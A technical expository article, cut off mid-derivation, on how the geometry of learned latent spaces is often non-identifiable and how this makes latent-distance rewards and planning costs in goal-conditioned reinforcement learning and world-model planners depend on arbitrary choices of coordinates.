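# Non-identifiability of latent geometry and the arbitrariness of latent-distance rewards

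## Encoders, latent spaces and rewards from distance to a goal

A latent-distance reward lets a designer specify a task with an image of the desired outcome, such as a photograph of a tidy table, instead of writing a formula for tidiness. A neural network turns that image and the current view from the machine's camera into two lists of numbers, and the machine gets more reward the closer the two lists are to each other. The reward therefore depends on what "close" means for these lists, which the network's training often leaves partly undetermined. Two networks that fit the same data equally well can differ in which of two outcomes they place nearer the goal. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data and the fitting procedure do not determine it, and the geometry of a learned representation is often non-identifiable.

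In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent, such as a robot arm, learns by trial and error. The state is the full condition of the agent's surroundings at one moment, including every joint angle and the position of every block. The agent usually receives only an observation, here a camera image. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. After each action the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The environment determines the states, the actions and their consequences. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer has to specify the reward.

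Ordinary RL trains a policy for one task, whereas goal-conditioned RL trains a single policy for many by giving it the goal as a second input. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites papers from 1993 and 2015 as the origins of the approach. The simplest reward is 1 when the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The policy then learns nothing from near misses, so designers often base the reward on distance to the goal instead.

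Some systems use a planner instead of a policy. A planner uses a learned model of the environment to predict the results of many candidate action sequences, then carries out the best one. The cost that a planner minimises is equivalent to the reward that a policy maximises with its sign flipped, so the same latent distance can be used to define either.

### Where an encoder's geometry comes from

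An encoder is a learned function $f$ that maps an observation $x$ to a latent vector $z = f(x)$, typically a few hundred numbers. Latent space is the space of all such vectors. Training methods for encoders differ in whether the loss (the quantity that training minimises) explicitly includes latent distance.

An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder $g$, which maps the latent vector back to an image. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$. Since the latent vector holds far fewer numbers than the image, the encoder has to compress. The loss measures distance only between images, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the latent vectors of two observations are, provided the decoder still produces the same reconstructions.

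A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each observation as a small Gaussian cloud, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance for each coordinate. Training draws a random point from the cloud, decodes it, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second penalises each cloud $q(z|x)$ for departing from a standard Gaussian centred on the origin, with a strength $\beta$ that the designer picks. This penalty affects the geometry by stopping the latent vectors from spreading out without limit. The random draw affects it too. If the clouds of two very different images overlap, a vector drawn from the overlap could have come from either image, and the decoder cannot reconstruct both from it, so training pushes such clouds apart.

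Contrastive training needs no decoder. It takes an observation $x$, a partner $x^+$ that belongs with it (another view of the same scene, or a later frame of the same video), and a batch of random observations $x_j$. A common loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(f(x)\cdot f(x_j)/\tau)},$$

where the sum includes the true partner and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the scores. The inner product $f(x)\cdot f(x^+)$ is a geometric quantity, so here the geometry enters the loss directly. It enters as an inner product, though, while the reward may later use a straight-line distance.

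A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the encoding of one observation from the encoding of another, for example the next video frame from the present frame and an action. Its basic loss is the squared latent distance between the predicted and actual encodings, $\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2$. On its own, this loss allows collapse, where the encoder maps every image to the same vector, so every prediction is perfect but the encodings are useless. To prevent collapse, researchers either freeze a pretrained encoder or add other mechanisms, such as a loss term that spreads the latent vectors out. The form of that term then shapes the latent space.

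### From distance to reward

The general form in Yu and colleagues is $r = -d(\phi(s), \psi(g))$, where $\phi$ and $\psi$ map the state and the goal into the same latent space. Usually one encoder does both jobs. Writing $z$ for the encoding of the current observation and $z_g$ for that of the goal, the common versions are

$$r_{\text{Euclidean}} = -\lVert z - z_g \rVert_2$$

$$r_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = -\sqrt{(z - z_g)^\top A\,(z - z_g)}$$

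$$r_{\text{cosine}} = \frac{z \cdot z_g}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_g\rVert}$$

$$r_{\text{threshold}} = 1 \text{ if } \lVert z - z_g\rVert_2 < \delta, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The Euclidean form weights every latent coordinate equally. The Mahalanobis form uses the matrix $A$ to weight directions differently, and setting $A = I$ recovers the Euclidean distance. The cosine form depends only on the angle between the two vectors, not their lengths. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) used it in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* to train a policy on goal images. The thresholded form, which *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) describes as common in goal-conditioned RL, counts any encoding within a radius $\delta$ of the goal encoding as a success.

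Some planners compute the distance differently. V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta, sums absolute differences instead of squared ones. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) encodes an image as 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each and uses the average squared difference over all 327,680 numbers as its cost.

All these formulas give their best score to an observation whose encoding equals the goal's. They differ in how they score near misses, which make up most of the observations an agent produces.

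### Visual RL with imagined goals

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, gave the approach its classic form. They wanted a robot to reach goals from images alone, with no sensor reporting where the objects were. They rejected the obvious reward, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the current and goal images, because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different in pixels. Different arrangements can also have similar pixel errors. Once a small puck on a plain table no longer overlaps its target spot, the error is about the same whether the puck is 5 cm or 50 cm away.

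Their method ran a random policy to collect images (10,000 for the simulated pushing tasks), trained a VAE on them with $\beta = 5$, and used the mean $\mu(x)$ as the encoding. It then trained a policy to reach goals sampled from the VAE's latent distribution, with a reward based on latent distance to the goal.

They derived that reward from a likelihood. The VAE encodes the current observation $s$ as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu(s)$ and diagonal covariance $\Sigma(s)$, so one can ask how probable the goal's encoding is under that cloud:

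$$\log q(z_g|s) = -\tfrac12 (z_g - \mu(s))^\top \Sigma(s)^{-1} (z_g - \mu(s)) - \tfrac12 \log\det \Sigma(s) + \text{const}.$$

The first term is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance with $A = \Sigma(s)^{-1}$. An agent that shrinks this distance therefore makes the goal more likely. (The equivalence is exact only when $\Sigma$ is the same for every observation. Otherwise the $\log\det$ term varies too, and Nair and colleagues leave it out.)

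They compared the Mahalanobis form, plain Euclidean distance and pixel error as rewards on a simulated puck-pushing task, keeping everything else fixed. Euclidean distance clearly outperformed the Mahalanobis form and led to faster learning than pixel error. They suspect that very small encoder variances produced enormous rewards in the Mahalanobis form. This is plausible because a coordinate with standard deviation 0.01 gets 10,000 times as much weight in the squared Mahalanobis distance as a coordinate with standard deviation 1.

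Nair and colleagues reply that the Euclidean version has the same effect, since it also draws $z$ towards $z_g$. That is true at the goal itself, but short of the goal the two versions can rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite orders. The Euclidean version is the one that worked, but the likelihood does not justify it, so its support is empirical. With it, a real robot arm left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from the target over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that measured distance in pixels.

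Rewards based on distances in an ordinary autoencoder's latent space did worse and often produced no meaningful behaviour. Nair and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's training, which gives those distances no probabilistic meaning. Their explanation is consistent with the autoencoder's loss, but the experiment does not test it separately, because the autoencoder baseline also chose its practice goals differently.

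*GoalLadder* (2025), which discovers goal images with help from a vision-language model, still trains a VAE and rewards the agent with the negative Euclidean distance to the goal in latent space.

### LeWorldModel

A more recent system replaces both the VAE and the policy. LeWorldModel, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, is a world model, meaning a network that predicts the effects of actions, and it plans with those predictions. It has about 15 million parameters and learns from recorded images and actions, with no rewards. Its encoder turns an image into 192 numbers. Its predictor takes recent encodings and actions and outputs the next encoding. The two train together on

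$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \text{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The first term is the JEPA prediction error. The second, SIGReg, prevents collapse. It projects a batch of encodings $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the one-dimensional distribution along each direction departs from a standard Gaussian. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution whose projections all match those of a Gaussian is itself that Gaussian. SIGReg therefore pushes the encodings toward a Gaussian distribution with variance one in every direction. This strongly constrains the overall shape of the distribution, but only the prediction term affects where each observation is encoded within it.

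At test time the networks stay fixed, and planning runs as a loop:

1. The encoder maps the current image to $z_1$ and the goal image to $z_g$.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution. Each covers 25 time steps, in five blocks of five actions.
3. For each sequence, the predictor runs forward on its own outputs, block by block, to a final predicted encoding $\hat z_H$.
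4. The planner scores the sequence by its cost, $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$.
5. It keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, refits the Gaussian to them and draws again. This is the cross-entropy method.
6. After 30 rounds (10 on some tasks) the robot carries out the mean of the last Gaussian, takes a new image and starts over.

With 30 rounds, a single plan comes out of 9,000 candidates, and the latent distance alone ranks them.

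The system works well on short tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. With goals 25 steps ahead in recorded trajectories, the system succeeded in 96% of trials. Adding a pixel-reconstruction loss during training lowered that to 86%. Maes and colleagues suggest this may be because the encoder then has to keep visual detail that is irrelevant to control. Success also depends on the search method, not just the distance. With the same model and distance, plain gradient descent succeeded in only 26% of trials.

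Planning this way assumes that a latent vector closer to the goal's corresponds to a state closer to the goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) states this assumption and disputes it. Hara and Suzuki (2026) point out in *Supervise What Decides Success* that the training loss does not enforce this correspondence. They also list the success criteria in LeWorldModel's evaluation. In the Cube task, where a robot arm carries a cube, only the cube's position counts, and it must end within 4 cm of its target. Push-T combines the position errors of the pusher and the block into one distance, and the block's angle must also be right. The planner uses the same cost formula for both tasks.

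### The block and the arm

Suppose a goal photograph shows a block on a mark and a robot arm parked beside it, and the robot has time for only one of two plans. The first puts the block on the mark but leaves the arm 5 cm from its position in the photograph. The second parks the arm exactly but leaves the block short of the mark. Whoever took the photograph probably cares about the block, but the photograph doesn't indicate which object matters. The planner computes the latent distance between each plan's predicted outcome and the goal, then carries out the plan with the smaller distance.

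The latent distance thus determines how much a centimetre of arm position counts relative to a centimetre of block position. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured this weighting in another latent planner, which penalised moving the hand by 5 cm 2.6 to 14 times as heavily as leaving the object off target. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a LeWorldModel case in which an outcome with the cube 10 cm from its goal scored better than one with the cube 1.5 cm away. Mendonca and colleagues had met the problem in 2021. With the cosine reward, their agent reached 73% of the goal poses for a simulated walker with no objects around it, but only 6% of the goals in a simulated kitchen. They blame the reward for putting too much weight on the robot's own position, which is the easiest thing to match.

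These rates follow from where the encoder places its images, and no designer chose them. Stretching latent space along the directions in which the block's position varies would change the rates and could reverse the robot's choice. The data and the loss may determine the amount of stretch, or a different amount may fit them equally well.

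## Which changes of latent coordinates training cannot detect

Stretching latent space is a reparametrization, an invertible change of latent coordinates with the rest of the model adjusted to compensate. Training rules out reparametrizations that worsen the fit to the data, but many leave the fit unchanged. In a linear model with a fixed Gaussian latent distribution, only rotations and reflections leave it unchanged, and they preserve straight-line distances. In a model built from flexible neural networks, the undetected changes can include nearly any smooth distortion.

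### Equivalent fits

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability distribution $P_\theta$ to the observations. The model is identifiable if two different settings of the parameters never give the same distribution:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

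Their example of a failure is a simulated coin. A program draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so the ratio is identifiable but $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately are not. For example, a program with $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and another with $\mu = \sigma = 2$ both print heads 84% of the time, so we can't tell them apart however many tosses we observe.

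In a latent-variable model the parameters are a decoder $g$ and a prior $P_z$, the distribution from which the model draws latent vectors. The model generates an observation by drawing $z$ from the prior, decoding it and perhaps adding noise. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, describe how two such models, $a$ and $b$, can differ while generating the same distribution of observations. An indeterminacy transformation is an invertible map $A$ of latent space that links two such models by

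$$g_b = g_a \circ A^{-1}.$$

Model $b$ undoes $A$ and then decodes as model $a$ does, so the image at address $z$ in model $a$ is at address $A(z)$ in model $b$. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a model strongly identifiable if the only such map is the identity (ignoring sets of probability zero), and otherwise weakly identifiable up to the set of maps that remain. They assume that no decoder sends two latent vectors to the same image. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* that a VAE need not meet this condition.

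Their main theorem is that a map $A$ is an indeterminacy transformation if and only if it both equals $g_b^{-1} \circ g_a$ for some decoders $g_a$ and $g_b$ that the designer allows and turns one allowed prior into another. A designer can therefore shrink the set of these transformations by restricting the decoder, the prior or both.

The theorem explains why only some models determine the scale of their latent coordinates. Factor analysis, a linear method, fixes the prior as a standard Gaussian. Doubling a latent coordinate would raise its variance from one to four and so fail the prior test. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for independent non-Gaussian sources in mixed signals, has the same linear form but lets the prior vary, so doubling a source and halving its weight in the decoder passes both tests. Similarly, a VAE with a fixed prior has a definite overall scale, but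 a plain autoencoder doesn't.

Some computations give the same answer in every equivalent model even when the latent vectors themselves differ. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call such a computation an identifiable task. Two laboratories could fit the same model to the same unlimited data, end up with different latent vectors, and still agree on its result. For latent distance, Syrota and colleagues write the requirement as

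$$d(z_1, z_2) = d\big(A(z_1), A(z_2)\big)$$

for every indeterminacy transformation $A$. A planner that only ranks outcomes can manage with less, since it needs every $A$ to preserve only the order of the distances to the goal.

### Rotations

Probabilistic PCA, a classical method for compressing data, has a linear decoder and a fixed Gaussian prior:

$$x = Wz + \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

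The observations then follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$. If we rotate every latent vector with a matrix $R$ and replace $W$ by $WR^\top$, the prior stays the same, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on distance from the origin. The covariance becomes $WR^\top R W^\top + \sigma^2 I$, which equals the old one because $R^\top R = I$. The data therefore carry no information about $R$.

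A rotation changes the meaning of each coordinate but preserves all Euclidean distances and all angles between latent vectors, so it leaves Euclidean and cosine rewards unchanged. But it can change the sum of absolute differences, which V-JEPA 2 uses as its planning cost. If the goal is at the origin, the outcomes $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.6)$ cost 1 and 1.2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they lie at $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0, 0.85)$ and cost 1.41 and 0.85, so a planner that minimizes this cost would switch from the first outcome to the second.

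### Rescaled coordinates and cosine similarity

Recommender systems show what happens when training leaves the scale of each coordinate open. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied matrix factorisation, which predicts which items a user will like. The data matrix $X$ has a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates it as $XAB^\top$, where each row of $B$ is an item's latent vector and each row of $XA$ a user's. The predicted score for a user and an item is the inner product of their vectors. One common training loss penalises the size of the product $AB^\top$:

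$$\lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert^2.$$

Let $D$ be any diagonal matrix with nonzero entries. Replacing $A$ by $AD$ and $B$ by $BD^{-1}$ leaves the product unchanged, because $ADD^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top$. Every prediction and the whole loss therefore stay the same, even though each latent coordinate has a new scale.

Engineers often measure the similarity of two items by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, but that cosine depends on $D$. Suppose two items have vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with cosine 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 raises the cosine to 0.98, and dividing it by 10 lowers the cosine to −0.98. The users' vectors change to compensate, so the predictions are identical in all three cases. Steck and colleagues found that in the full-rank version, where the latent vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted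 choice of $D$ makes the cosine between every two different items exactly zero.

They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained 50-dimensional vectors. Three reasonable choices of $D$ gave very different similarities between items, although all three models made the same predictions.

The product also stays the same when any invertible matrix $M$, not just a diagonal one, multiplies $A$ and its inverse cancels it in $B^\top$. Every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, then a diagonal rescaling, then another rotation or reflection, so a loss that is unchanged by rotations, reflections and diagonal rescalings is unchanged by all invertible linear maps.

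Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts this mathematics but puts the blame on the training. If training keeps every item vector at length one, a rescaling that stretches some coordinates and shrinks others will generally push vectors off the unit sphere, so it is no longer available. On the sphere, cosine and Euclidean distance also rank outcomes identically, because

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v \qquad \text{when } \lVert u \rVert = \lVert v \rVert = 1.$$

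Normalising after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already changed the angles.

The argument is essentially right, but Bouhsine's proof has a gap because gains in one coordinate can cancel losses in another. If every item vector has the form $(\pm 0.707, \pm 0.707)$, multiplying the squared first coordinates by 1.5 and the squared second coordinates by 0.5 keeps every length at one, but the cosine between $(0.707, 0.707)$ and $(0.707, -0.707)$ rises from 0 to 0.5. Such cancellation is unlikely when thousands of vectors point in varied directions. With enough vectors in general position, keeping every length at one excludes every linear map except rotations and reflections, which don't affect cosines.

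The reply covers encoders whose training loss compares normalised vectors directly, as in contrastive methods such as SimCLR and CLIP. It doesn't cover models trained on unnormalised inner products, as Bouhsine concedes. It also doesn't cover some encoders with unit-length outputs. If those outputs feed a flexible decoder, rotating each circle of latitude on the sphere by a different angle changes the cosines but not the reconstructions, because the decoder can undo the rotation. Even when training determines a unique similarity, that similarity may weight the wrong things, with angles that depend more on the robot's arm than on the block.

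### Linear maps in a JEPA

A JEPA's prediction loss compares latent vectors directly, so one might expect it to fix their geometry. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, note that when prediction is perfect, it leaves every invertible linear map open. Let $f$ be the encoder and $p$ the predictor, and suppose that $p(f(x)) = f(x^+)$ for every observation $x$ and the observation $x^+$ that follows it. For any invertible matrix $A$, define a new encoder and predictor by

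$$f_A(x) = A f(x), \qquad p_A(z) = A\, p(A^{-1} z).$$

The new predictor converts its input to the old coordinates, predicts there and converts the result back. Its error is

$$p_A(f_A(x)) - f_A(x^+) = A\,p(A^{-1}A f(x)) - A f(x^+) = A\,\big[\,p(f(x)) - f(x^+)\,\big].$$

The bracketed term is the original error, which is zero, so the error in the new coordinates is also zero. For example, if the encoding has one coordinate for the block and one for the arm, $A$ can stretch the block coordinate a hundredfold and the model still predicts perfectly.

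If the prediction error is a nonzero vector $e$ in the old coordinates, it is $Ae$ in the new ones. Rotations and reflections preserve its length, but other matrices generally change it. Setting $A = 0.1\,I$ divides the squared error by 100 without making the predictions more useful, and repeated shrinking leads to collapse. A prediction loss alone is therefore unchanged by linear maps when the error is zero, but can otherwise be lowered by shrinking the latents, so the term that prevents collapse has to set their scale.

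LeWorldModel's SIGReg pushes encodings toward a unit-variance Gaussian. If they match it exactly, applying a linear map $A$ gives them the covariance $AA^\top$, which equals the identity only when $A$ is a rotation or reflection. SIGReg therefore excludes every linear map that would change Euclidean distances, but not every nonlinear map that would.

### Smooth maps and flexible decoders

Let $h$ be any smooth invertible map of latent space. Replacing an autoencoder's encoder $f$ with $h \circ f$ and its decoder $g$ with $g \circ h^{-1}$ leaves every reconstruction unchanged, because $g(h^{-1}(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x))$. If the networks can represent the new functions, the reconstruction loss is therefore the same for every $h$. *SJEPA* (2026) proves the corresponding result for predictors. If a predictor $p$ matches the next encoding perfectly, then for any invertible $h$, even a discontinuous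 one, the encoder $h \circ f$ and predictor $h \circ p \circ h^{-1}$ also give perfect predictions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) likewise notes that an expressive predictor can compensate for a nonlinear distortion of the encoder without changing the loss.

The table shows what each group of maps preserves. Topology here means the features that continuous stretching and bending do not change, such as whether a region is in one piece or has a hole.

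| Undetected change | Where it arises | Distances | Distance ratios | Order of distances | Topology | Which points coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | Probabilistic PCA | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| One factor for all coordinates | Special case of the next row | changed | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| A separate factor for each coordinate | Matrix factorisation with a penalty on the product | changed | kept only along parallel lines | changed | kept | kept |
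| All invertible linear maps | JEPA with a linear predictor and zero error | changed | kept only along parallel lines | changed | kept | kept |
| All smooth invertible maps | Autoencoder with a flexible decoder | changed | changed | changed | kept | kept |
| All invertible maps | Perfect prediction with an unrestricted predictor | changed | changed | changed | changed | kept |

Every row keeps the last column, so none of these changes affects which observations match the goal exactly. Syrota and colleagues point out that a distance of 0 for identical points and 1 for all others is identifiable in every such model, but it reveals almost nothing about similarity. A reward based on it would be the all-or-nothing reward that latent distance was meant to replace. (They go on to construct more informative distances that also survive every smooth map.)

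### A rotation that reorders the goal's neighbours

A fixed prior removes many smooth maps but far from all of them. Take a two-dimensional latent space with a standard Gaussian prior, and rotate each point $z$ about the origin by an angle of $\pi$ times its own distance from the origin:

$$S(z) = R(\pi \lVert z \rVert)\, z,$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the matrix that rotates by $\alpha$ radians. A point at distance 0.5 makes a quarter turn and a point at distance 1 makes a half turn, so $S$ stirs the plane like a spoon in a cup.

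$S$ preserves the prior. Under a standard Gaussian, a point's direction from the origin is uniformly distributed at every distance. Rotating a whole circle by a fixed angle keeps the distribution on that circle uniform and doesn't change any point's distance from the origin. Replacing the decoder $g$ with $g \circ S^{-1}$ therefore leaves the distribution of generated images unchanged.

Let the goal be encoded at $(1, 0)$, and let the planner choose between two outcomes.

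| | Before the rotation | Distance to goal | After the rotation | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | (1, 0) | – | (−1, 0) | – |
| Outcome P | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 1.118 |
| Outcome Q | (0.5, 0.866) | 1.0 | (−0.5, −0.866) | 1.0 |

Outcome Q lies on the same circle as the goal, so the two turn together and stay at distance 1. Outcome P turns half as far, so its distance from the goal grows from 0.5 to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.118$. The planner therefore picks P with the original encoder and Q with the stirred one. If the block is on its mark in P and the arm is parked correctly in Q, the choice of latent coordinates determines which of the two the robot does.

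The half turn can be generalized by turning a point at distance $r$ by $c\pi r$, for any constant $c$. Every $c$ preserves the prior, and all the resulting models have the same likelihood. The squared distance from P to the goal becomes $1.25 - \cos(c\pi/2)$, so as $c$ goes from 0 to 2, the distance takes every value from 0.5 to 1.5. It passes Q's distance of 1 at about $c = 0.84$.

### Hyvärinen and Pajunen's result

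A different prior might exclude such maps, as it does in linear ICA. If the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, a linear model determines them up to order, sign and scale, a result that *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) traces to mathematicians of the 1930s to 1950s. Rotations of Gaussian sources are the one important exception.

With nonlinear decoders, this protection disappears. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the decoder there are always infinitely many solutions, and a journal paper followed in 1999. One construction goes back to Darmois in 1952. Given two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

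$$u(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1).$$

The value $u(\xi_1, \xi_2)$ is the rank of $\xi_2$ among the values that $x_2$ takes when $x_1 = \xi_1$, expressed as a fraction. Whatever the value of $x_1$, this rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so $u$ is independent of $x_1$. The pair $(x_1, u)$ therefore counts as independent sources. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) remarks, this is absurd, since any observed variable could then pass for one of the sources. One could also start from a scrambled mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and construct a second variable independent of it in the same way.

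Rotations that vary with distance, like the one above, give another family of solutions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) credits them to Hyvärinen and Pajunen and describes them for a uniform prior on a cube. Points in a ball inside the cube are rotated about its centre by an angle that falls smoothly to zero at the ball's surface, and points outside the ball stay fixed. This keeps the prior uniform, so two equivalent models can agree on every encoding except those in one small ball. If that ball contains the goal away from its centre, the models can assign different distances between the goal and states near it.

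Changing the shape of the prior doesn't make the coordinates identifiable either. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes a method that works for any smooth prior with independent coordinates. It transforms each coordinate separately to make it Gaussian, rotates the result, and then reverses the first transformation. This mixes the coordinates but leaves their distribution unchanged.

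These constructions assume that the observations are independent draws, with no information about their order. Video and action records contain more information, which under suitable assumptions can greatly shrink the group of coordinate changes that training cannot detect. For example, *DSReg* (2026) describes Gaussian conditions under which only a rotation remains undetected.

### When the loss breaks the tie

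The indeterminacy transformations of a latent-variable model are symmetries of its likelihood, meaning they don't change the probability the model gives to the data. But training often minimises a loss other than the negative log-likelihood, and a transformation that preserves the likelihood can still raise that loss. Training then selects one geometry even though others fit the data equally well.

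The VAE is the clearest case. With $\beta = 1$, its objective for an image $x$ equals

$$\log p(x) - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z|x)\big),$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's Gaussian cloud and $p(z|x)$, the exact posterior, is the distribution of latent vectors that could have produced the image. The cloud has no correlations between coordinates, so if the exact posterior is a tilted ellipse, the cloud can't match it, and the objective suffers.

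Stirring latent space tilts posteriors in this way. Suppose the goal image has a small, round posterior at $(1, 0)$. The rotation $S$ shears it, because points slightly farther out turn slightly more. Near the goal's new position, the sheared posterior has covariance proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \pi \\ \pi & 1 + \pi^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best cloud without correlations then falls short by $\tfrac12 \log(1 + \pi^2)$, or about 1.2 natural-log units, although the likelihood $\log p(x)$ hasn't changed. A VAE would therefore score better with the unstirred coordinates. The difference arises because the encoder has no correlations, which designers usually leave out to keep the computation simple. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies in which VAE training pushed different latent coordinates to change the image in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues, who wrote one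 of these studies, call the effect accidental in their title.

A JEPA has no likelihood over images, so training can detect a change of latent coordinates only if it changes the loss. If the encodings are Gaussian and the predictions perfect, stirring changes neither SIGReg nor the prediction error. If the predictions have small errors that are equally likely in all directions, the loss is lower for the unstirred encoder. At distance 1 from the origin, for example, the shear from stirring multiplies the average squared length of these errors by $(2 + \pi^2)/2$, or about six. Which encoder has the lower loss therefore depends on how large the prediction errors are in each direction, which needn't correspond to how much the designer cares about each object.

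Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of a network's weights, can also fix the scale of a coordinate. Suppose an encoder multiplies a feature by $a$, the decoder multiplies the result by $b$, and fitting the data requires $ab = 6$. The pairs $(6, 1)$ and about $(2.45, 2.45)$ fit equally well, but the squared weights sum to 37 for the first pair and 12 for the second, so the penalty selects the balanced pair.

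Steck and colleagues analysed the same effect in matrix factorisation. When the loss penalises user vectors and item vectors separately, instead of their product $AB^\top$, the solution is unique up to rotation. Each principal direction of the data then counts in the squared distance between items in proportion to $\sigma_i - \lambda$, where $\sigma_i$ is the direction's singular value (its strength in the data) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With a small $\lambda$, a direction with singular value 100 counts about 25 times as much as one with singular value 4. Designers usually add such a penalty to prevent overfitting, but here it also sets the relative weights of the directions. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those weights give the best similarities.

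Without any penalty, the optimiser still has to stop somewhere. For a loss $L(ab)$, gradient descent with very small steps changes the two weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -b\,L'(ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -a\,L'(ab),$$

which keep $a^2 - b^2$ constant throughout training. The initial weights therefore determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches. Starting from $(1, 1)$, it ends at $(2.45, 2.45)$. Starting from $(5, 0.1)$, it ends at about $(5.13, 1.17)$. Both models reconstruct the feature perfectly, but in the second it counts 4.4 times as much toward squared latent distance.

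## When a different distance means a different goal

How a reward uses latent distance determines whether weighting features differently in that distance changes what an agent does. Some rewards have the same optimal behaviour under every invertible reparametrization, while for others even squaring the distance changes the optimal behaviour.

### Exact goals and final states

Suppose the encoder is injective, so it never maps two different states to the same latent vector, and the agent can reach the goal exactly. An invertible reparametrization doesn't change which states share a latent vector, so the goal remains the only state at distance zero. If the reward depends only on the final state, an optimal agent therefore ends at the goal, however much the reparametrization distorts the rest of latent space. Stirring latent space reversed the order of outcomes P and Q, but an agent that could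 reach the goal would choose neither.

Some changes of distance are harmless even for near misses. If only the final state counts and the goal is fixed, any increasing function of distance ranks outcomes in the same order as the distance itself. The planners in LeWorldModel and *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* score only the last predicted encoding, so taking the square root of their cost wouldn't change which plan is best. It wouldn't change the search either, because the cross-entropy method uses the costs only to select the lowest-cost candidates. (A planner that follows the gradient of the cost would take different steps.) Stretching one latent coordinate, however, can reorder the outcomes.

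This second guarantee also requires predictable outcomes. Suppose one plan always ends at distance 2 from the goal, and another ends at distance 0 or 3 with equal probability. The gamble has the lower average distance (1.5 versus 2) but the higher average squared distance (4.5 versus 4), so squaring the distance changes which plan is preferred. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) classify changes to a reward by the decisions they leave unchanged. They point out that a ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose well when outcomes are random. A change to the return preserves every choice between gambles only if it multiplies the return by a positive constant and adds a constant.

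### Goals out of reach

If the agent can't match the goal exactly, the choice of latent coordinates determines which compromise is best. Return to the robot that has to place a block and park its arm, and suppose that it lacks the time to do both perfectly. Whatever it does, the block's error $b$ and the arm's error $a$ add up to 6 cm. An encoder has one latent coordinate for each error and stretches the block's coordinate by a factor $k$, so the robot minimises

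$$k^2 b^2 + a^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + b = 6,$$

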